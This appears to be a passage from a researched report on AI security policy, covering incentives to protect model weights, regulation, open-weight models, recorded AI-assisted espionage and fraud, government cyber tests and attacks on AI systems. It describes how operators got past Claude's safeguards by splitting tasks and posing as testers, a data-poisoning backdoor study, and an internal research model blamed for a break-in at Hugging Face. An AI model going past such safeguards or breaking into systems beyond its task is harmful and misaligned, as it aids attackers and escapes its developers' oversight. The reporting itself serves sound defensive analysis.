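Customers may give AI developers some of the incentive to invest in security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, which gives its provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally raises that investment further. This is a good reason to expect progress on faults that customers notice. It is a weaker reason to expect protection against theft, because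 a hospital attacked with the help of a stolen model may never have been the developer's customer.

Liability is another possibility. A developer that expected to pay the full $11 billion would buy the protection at once, but a small firm that could never pay that much has little reason to worry about most of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurers will reliably correct this problem for smaller AI firms but make much less difference for the largest ones. It also identifies a race for market share and a shared reputation as possible reasons that firms take too little care. If one company's disaster would discredit the whole industry, each company has some incentive to let the others pay for preventing it.

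#### What developers have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their model weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. The commitments are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that would introduce stronger protection "if and when" it saw evidence that its models had dangerous skills. The reviewers gave it no credit for quantified containment thresholds because it had set none. The newsletter ailabwatch criticised Anthropic's policy at the time for exempting insiders, probably many of them, from its security standard and for promising protection against states without yet specifying what that protection would be.

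Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, report that former employees of leading laboratories described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down. They add that a company may be less willing to invest if it believes its rivals are not. However, they acknowledge that these firms have money, expertise and valuable property to protect.

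None of this measures how far actual spending falls short of what would be best for everyone. The premise is most convincing for defence against states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private money, laboratories could reach level 3 on RAND's scale in about a year and level 4, which covers highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years. They estimate that level 5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND asked its reviewers to check for it, but the conflict of interest remains.

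### Should governments require protection or supply it?

If developers spend too little on security, either the government or the industry itself could set rules. Mitch and colleagues compared the security rules of several American industries. After widespread card fraud, the payment card industry created its own standards, because one careless shop or payment processor could endanger the others. Electricity companies also began with voluntary standards, but some did not fully comply. After a series of blackouts, including the largest in the grid's history in 2003, Congress made such standards enforceable.

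Public enforcement also has weaknesses. The office that enforces American rules on health data lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. Officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and the legal authority for their security programme for these plants lapsed in 2023. A badly staffed regulator could impose the $60 million cost in the example without achieving the reduction in risk.

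Mitch and colleagues set out four options for securing AI: binding government standards, security conditions for companies that sell to the government, certification by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. Binding standards would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden. In their view, the choice depends largely on how dangerous policymakers think AI is, since there is little precedent for a private laboratory's security lapse causing great harm to society. After consulting more than 200 experts, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) concluded in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that self-governance would not be enough and that governments must set minimum standards for everyone.

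The case for governments supplying protection is stronger at the top of RAND's scale, because they have counterintelligence services, secure sites, classified intelligence about attackers, and staff who can imitate a foreign state's hackers. A company cannot simply buy these. Supplying protection can also cost a government less than it seems. In the invented example, the developer would be willing to pay the rest if it received a subsidy of slightly more than $20 million a year, whereas a legal requirement would make it pay the full cost.

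Public money might do more good outside the AI companies. Rescorla recommends that governments identify the most important systems in hospitals, transport, power and water, and help secure both those systems and widely used open-source software. If that work cut the outside loss in the example from $10 billion to $400 million, the extra protection at the laboratory would no longer be worth its price. A government that accepts the first four premises should therefore compare the two kinds of spending before it regulates developers.

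### Free models and the limits of secrecy

Only one of the four main objections, the one about open-weight models, can defeat the argument. It applies only to particular models and to secrecy, which is one part of security. The other three objections limit what secure development can achieve or affect how governments should pursue it.

The objection is that guarding a model is pointless if anyone can download an equally good one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as described earlier. The gap extends beyond hacking. CAISI (2026) judged the overall ability of GLM-5.2, which its Chinese maker released in June 2026, to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, found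 longer delays of up to 10 to 14 months before open-weight models matched the first systems at finding and confirming flaws, but treats those figures as upper limits.

The newest results show that freely available models still trail closed ones but are becoming more capable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target runs, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. By December, the new model performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches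 Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tests.

A gap of five months reduces the value of secrecy but doesn't remove it. Suppose the $10 billion of outside damage in the example builds up evenly over two years, and an equally capable model becomes free after five months. After that, the thief could have done the same harm without stealing anything, so the theft accounts for only about $2 billion of the damage. Protection is still worth $60 million a year. The outside loss would fall below $0.5 billion only if the free model arrived within about five weeks.

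The objection therefore holds against spending heavily to keep an older model secret when free models already equal it, but it does not hold for the newest models, especially unreleased ones, because stealing those would give a thief the longest lead over everyone else.

#### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which benefits them only if they use it. Commey considers a policy of giving selected defenders a model before the public receives it. Early access gives these defenders a real head start only if their protection is working before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute.

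His illustrative figure is that sophisticated attackers need a little over a year on average to get a substitute. If public release comes after six months, a rough calculation from his assumptions gives a defender that needs six months on average to put protection in place about a 52% chance of being ready first. One that needs a year has about a 32% chance. Faster protection at hospitals and power companies can therefore be as important as better security at the laboratory.

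Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open-weight models. Rescorla doubts that this would stop illicit users, who already have capable models and can get new ones from other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on their own push users towards less visible and less well-governed services and make poorer countries more dependent on a few suppliers. Both arguments apply more strongly to a ban in one country than to laboratory security, because securing a laboratory does not deprive anyone of an open-weight model they already have.

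Secure development also requires preventing tampering, not just keeping secrets. A company that plans to release its weights must still stop intruders from altering them first. Rescorla describes how someone could tune a programming model to write insecure code only for certain organisations, and users would have trouble telling this sabotage from ordinary mistakes. Wide distribution makes tampering more harmful, so the open-weight objection does not apply to this kind of protection.

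### Openness as a defence

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy can hurt the people it is meant to help. AISI itself uses open weights in some of its safety research. Other users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it if the provider changes or withdraws its product.

Commey shows that, under his assumptions, restricting access to a model would delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers exactly when those attackers find substitutes faster. With his illustrative figures, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year, so public release would give new access to a larger share of defenders. But it would also help casual attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a model. Each of the policies he compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some set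 of assumptions, and he lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured.

An incident in July 2026 supports the objection. An autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers. Mozilla's experience is evidence against the objection, since the model that helped it was closed.

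Full openness also has drawbacks for defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that releasing weights, training data and code together gives attackers more to work with. The sensible response to the Hugging Face case is to give trusted defenders dependable access. Commey suggests, for example, an emergency service for identified incident teams or a vetted model that they run themselves. The objection shows that a government should not count every restriction as a gain in security, but it gives no reason to let a foreign intelligence service take the weights.

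### Dangers from inside the company

Securing an AI lab against intruders does not protect users from the lab's owners. Rescorla warns that a model provider can misuse its customers' data or deliberately give them false answers. He notes that the chatbot Grok had at one point been tuned to praise Elon Musk effusively. A model can also do damage that neither its owner nor any attacker intended. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in and identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause.

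This objection is correct, and security alone is not enough to make AI safe. But the argument for secure development still holds, just as a bank still needs a vault even though a banker could embezzle. Some protections improve both security and safety. Gekker and colleagues include AI agents among the possible attackers and recommend detailed limits on what an agent may do. A control that stops an intruder from copying the weights to an outside computer may also stop a misbehaving model from doing so.

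The two aims can still conflict, because a developer that restricts access to its work to keep out spies also makes it harder for outsiders to discover misconduct. Gekker and colleagues rank independent assessment and auditing of AI companies among the field's top ten priorities. A government that demands more secrecy has more reason to demand these checks as well.

### Rules that favour large firms

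Security has fixed costs. The hypothetical $60 million would be 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 60% for one that takes in $100 million. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep smaller companies out of the market and might help foreign competitors that face weaker rules. Boulanin and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms felt far less equipped than major AI companies to deal with dual-use risks.

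Large firms may welcome some restrictions for commercial reasons. Commey points out that controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription income and keeps its users dependent, whether or not it gives defenders extra time. A laboratory may therefore prefer more restriction than is best for society. Officials should be cautious when a company cites national security as a reason to limit its rivals' products.

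Lawmakers can reduce the problem by how they design the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Mitch and colleagues recommend scaling requirements to a company's risk and capacity. Shared public facilities could spare smaller firms some of the cost. Common standards can also help a careful company, because its competitors can no longer save money by neglecting security. However, a threshold based on size would exempt a small laboratory with a model worth stealing, and thieves would have good reason to target it first.

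## What have hostile states and criminals done with AI?

Spies, extortionists, fraudsters and propagandists have all used AI in real operations. In the cases made public so far, it has mostly let them do what they already did, but faster, with fewer people and against more targets. Government tests suggest that the newest models could do more than that, and intelligence agencies expect worse soon.

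These kinds of evidence deserve different weight. A recorded attack shows what somebody did with a model, while a test shows only what a model could do under the tester's conditions. A forecast deserves only as much weight as the reasons given for it. The records of attacks are also limited, because most come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models involved and can see only their own customers. Their reports will not include a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

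### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

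The operators had built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Once a person had chosen a target, Claude surveyed its network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It needed a person's approval before attacking, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or taking data out. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

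Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure leaves out considerable preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that building the program was the hardest part and that people had to do it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The group therefore saved a lot of labour, but it still needed skilled engineers and had to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes gave passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

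Outsiders questioned the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic also complained that Anthropic had not published the indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had sped up.

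The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and a nine-to-six working day with weekends off. He said he could not reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and she suspected they wanted Washington to notice.

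Anthropic could read the operators' requests, so its account of what Claude did is better supported than its account of who the operators were and how much they gained.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's next major collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), is better documented and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

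They used AI at every stage, and the most novel use was to avoid detection. Security products detect malicious software partly by features that defenders have seen before. The Russian group had AI agents monitor whether any product detected its software, then alter and rebuild it until none did. A new detection normally creates days or weeks of work for the attacker. Anthropic argues that automation shifts that burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory".

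This case has some outside support. Microsoft published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, and Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian group. Anthropic also names the malicious programs used, so other defenders can look for them.

Criminals worked in much the same way. Anthropic disrupted several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another operator broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the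 work. A similar chain of compromises made the Salesloft–Drift breach so widespread, but each step now takes much less human labour.

Some of the other attackers had few resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in one month. A lone political activist attacked European parties using AI accounts whose access keys he had stolen. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state is behind it.

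That conclusion rests on cases that Anthropic selected as the "most notable and novel", and Anthropic says they are not typical. Anthropic also studied a wider sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Even this sample includes only users whom Anthropic caught, and careless users are easier to catch.

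Every cyber operation in the September collection used Anthropic's ordinary commercial models rather than Mythos or Fable, its most capable models at the time. Restricting the most capable models would therefore not have prevented these attacks, although it may have prevented others.

### Fraud and ransomware

The records on fraud reveal more about how swindlers use AI than about how much money they make from it. One operation that OpenAI shut down in 2025, probably based in Cambodia, ran "task scams", which offer victims easy online work and then get them to pay the supposed employer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the swindlers used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent the people who supposedly sent them. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps, and a shop for stolen payment cards that showed customers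 the victims' addresses on a map.

Potential victims use the same chatbots to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This ratio doesn't measure harm, because a scammer can send one persuasive message to thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious message protects only their own bank account. OpenAI also found that offenders increasingly combined several companies' models, so each company sees only part of a scheme.

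For ransomware, the evidence is weaker still. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, but only as an experiment. The suspected ShinyHunters operators extorted money by threatening to publish data, and Anthropic's figures for them cover records and victims, not payments. Total losses to AI-assisted crime would be hard to calculate because, although banks and police can add up what victims lost, victims usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them.

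### Propaganda from Russia and Iran

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian effort to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people, who did real research and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

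The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to make propaganda, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report such an event. After the story reached Poland, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. But the operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of their success.

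The Iranian campaign benefited more from the technology. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, but the operators' social media comments drew few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate outlets would accept. OpenAI could not identify the people responsible but thought the activity looked like that of a commercial firm working for hire.

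OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Its other cases are consistent with that. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian front, whose website carried stolen academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and found that it had reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that the operations it covers all used AI-generated content but differed greatly in what they achieved. Easily produced text evidently helps propagandists less than a trusted outlet willing to publish it.

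### What AISI's tests show

One of AISI's two measures of hacking ability uses short, separate tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. AISI calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the task length models can handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate was eight months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

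Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because the models almost always succeeded at its longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on those. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, so its results understate what the models can do.

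AISI's other method is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The results changed quickly during 2026.

| Published | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
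| May | Cooling Tower: a company with industrial control systems | The later Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, the first model to do so |
| December | Zero Energy: stronger security controls | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run |

No model had finished The Last Ones before April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do a year earlier. But these networks had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

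The designers of Zero Energy, the December test, gave it stronger controls and did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find routes that nobody had planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, and the institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it. The test was meant to last but was out of date almost at once, as the headline of Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) indicates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations to rethink their risks.

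AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would have to bypass those safeguards to get the same results. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model, or an intruder using an equally capable open-weight one, would not face that obstacle.

Attempts are also cheap. AISI calculated in July that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the three, but at that price a criminal can afford to fail many times and keep trying.

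Recorded misuse of AI in biology is rare, and most of the public evidence comes from tests. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) cites a benchmark on which frontier models of 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists. She notes that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the areas in which it disrupted activity in 2026.

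### How exceptional was Mythos?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected companies and agencies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the question using public evidence.

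Epoch AI's comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on the difference between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. An attacker must first notice that a program mishandles some input, then work out exactly which input will give him control. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people who had called the two models equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

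The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

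In a June 2026 letter to the US government, more than 100 security specialists similarly called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were arguing against a temporary federal restriction on the models, so they had a reason to play down the models' advantage. Epoch AI's comparison supports their claim about finding flaws but contradicts it about exploiting them. Mythos did not stay exceptional for long, since the freely downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos's successor on some of AISI's tests by December.

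### Senator Warner's remark

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Many people online took a remark by Warner to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces the misreading to social media users who repeated the quotation without its context. *The Economist* had quoted Warner accurately. He had been arguing that the law should require tests of advanced models before release.

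An unnamed US official gave a more modest account twelve days later. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the exercise together under Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

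In both accounts, the model found weaknesses in highly secure systems very quickly, which is serious in itself, but the accounts differ on whether it got in. Warner was repeating what a general had told him, the official was anonymous, and no one has published the results. Until someone does, the remark is weak evidence that Mythos can get through a classified network's defences, and no evidence of an attack by an enemy.

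### The Five Eyes forecast

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes issued a joint warning. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The warning, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), predicts that within months frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

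The agencies gave no evidence for the forecast, such as incidents, test results or intelligence, and did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that the public would be able to get advanced hacking abilities within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict access. It added that many independent experts had been saying the same.

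Secret services often have reasons for not showing their evidence, but here they could have cited public figures, because AISI had published its doubling times only weeks before. Events since then also support the forecast, at least as CyberScoop understood it. Within six months, an open-weight model equalled Mythos 5 on some tests, and by then the best closed models could break into a better-protected network. But it is easier to predict what models can do than how much damage people will do with them, and the agencies gave no damage figures that anyone could check.

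The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, restrict who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also recommended using AI for defence. The agencies admitted that these actions "are not new", and CyberScoop wrote that the guidance had hardly changed in decades. The old advice is still appropriate if AI-assisted intruders mostly exploit old weaknesses, as the recorded cases suggest they do. But organisations that have ignored it for years may need more than another reminder.

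### What cyberattacks have cost

The best-known figures for large losses all come from before capable AI.

| Attack | Estimated harm |
|---|---|
| Ransomware in American health care, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide |
| Ransomware against Costa Rica's government, 2022 | About 2.4% of a year's GDP |

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) repeats the estimate of Costa Rica's losses from the 2022 attack, which happened before ChatGPT was released later that year. The attackers hit more than 20 government agencies, and the country declared a national emergency. As a share of the economy affected, the loss was far larger than that from the 2017 attacks, which was about 0.01% of world output. A small country whose ministries share weak systems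 can suffer a national crisis from an attack that would barely show up in global statistics.

Such estimates need care. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". The two numbers can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is 10% of about $41 billion, and the continent's GDP is well over $2 trillion. The figure for deaths is also uncertain, because the patients were already very ill and no one can be sure which would otherwise have survived.

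These losses show how much damage attackers could do without AI, so they are a baseline for judging its effect, not evidence that it has raised the cost. A minister who cites Costa Rica's losses as an example of AI risk is describing the weakness of the systems that AI-assisted attackers now face.

### Why earlier predictions of catastrophe failed

Warnings of digital disaster are older than modern AI. In 2010 *The Economist* illustrated a cover story on cyber war with a city under an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and the American defence secretary Leon Panetta later warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* gives three reasons why neither happened and discusses whether each will still hold with AI.

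One protection is that people rarely trust their lives to computers alone. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every aircraft already in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers had other ways to work. Hospitals are the main exception. This protection should survive AI unless organisations decide to do without a manual alternative. There are some signs of carelessness. Few households have anyone monitoring their electric car charger, and the suspected ShinyHunters operators who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the current in chargers in customers' homes, though this was a criminal's boast.

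Another reason is that very few attackers could carry out the most destructive operations, and those few had cause to hold back. The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme in 2010 and of the French television station TV5 Monde in 2015 took years of preparation. American officials believe that China could attack critical infrastructure in the United States but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. The Blavatnik essay describes this dependence on a few attackers' restraint as the most worrying part of the balance, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier for groups with less to lose.

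The cases from 2026 partly support that. Undergraduates and a lone activist now do work that recently required a team, but the newcomers in Anthropic's cases have so far mostly stolen data, money and secrets. Whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely depends largely on why nobody caused one before. If the people who wanted one lacked the skill, as the essay argues of some terrorist groups, AI removes the obstacle. If almost everybody with the skill preferred profit or feared retaliation, spreading the skill will bring more theft and espionage, but sabotage will remain rare. Past experience fits both explanations, because until recently hardly anyone had the skill without also having something to lose.

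Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Epoch AI notes that sceptics also point to OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5, which led to no disaster although the model matched the early version of Mythos Preview on many tests. The surge of published vulnerabilities in April and May 2026 is partly a success for the defence, since companies can't repair flaws they don't know about. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, and the flaw remains open on every computer whose owner has not installed the repair. Epoch AI expects that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos would force everyone to install repairs much faster. A large software company with early access to the best models can probably manage that, but a ministry that runs unsupported software with a handful of technicians probably can't. Costa Rica's experience in 2022 shows how expensive that can be.

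## How are AI companies and their models attacked, and what protects them?

Before an AI model reaches customers, data collectors gather the text it learns from, engineers train it, and a company runs it on rented computers. Outside suppliers provide software at every step. Attackers can get in at any of these points. The most disputed method, distillation, requires only access to the service the company already sells to the public.

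### Attacks at each stage of a model's life

An attacker who gets material into the training data can poison it, so that the model learns behaviour its makers did not intend. Poisoning is hard to detect because the model may behave normally until a prompt contains a phrase the attacker has chosen. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and other institutions trained models of four sizes to test how much material poisoning takes. About 250 planted documents were enough for each, although the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. But the planted phrase only made the models write gibberish, and the largest had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a frontier model has. Planting subtler behaviour in a bigger model may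 be harder.

Once training is finished, intruders and dishonest employees can copy or alter the weights. The size of the files helps defenders a little, because copying them out takes time. A model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, to give its staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

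Some users of a deployed model will try jailbreaks or prompt injection. Others make small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a fraudster adjusts a payment until the bank's filter passes it. Users can also extract training data that a model has memorised. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details. Unauthorised users can also get into restricted services. In April 2026, according to Security Management, Anthropic was investigating claims that this had happened with Mythos.

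Attackers can reach an AI company indirectly, through its suppliers. In December 2022 somebody published a malicious package with the same name as a component that test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, installed automatically. Developers who updated those versions while the malicious package was available installed it on their machines. Data-labelling firms, cloud providers and resellers of access to models create similar risks, because each handles something that the AI company cannot fully monitor.

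### Guidelines, laws and security levels

In November 2023 Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. China's were not among them. The guidelines divide the work into four stages:

1. **Design.** Work out who might attack the system and what they could gain, and choose a model with that in mind.
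2. **Development.** Check suppliers, and keep track of data, models and prompts.
3. **Deployment.** Protect the model and the computers it runs on, prepare for incidents, and release only after security testing.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** Watch the system's inputs and behaviour, and deliver updates safely.

The agencies put most of the responsibility on providers, because users of an AI product often cannot see its weaknesses. They also warned that an attacker might reconstruct a model's abilities just by querying it. The later dispute over distillation centers on this risk.

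The British government turned this advice into a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles also cover the disposal of old data and models, which the guidelines did not. The code assigns duties to separate groups, such as developers, the operators who put a system into use and the custodians of its data. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to claim compliance and "should" for what it recommends. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code in 2025 and then a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital or ministry can require suppliers to meet it as a condition of a contract.

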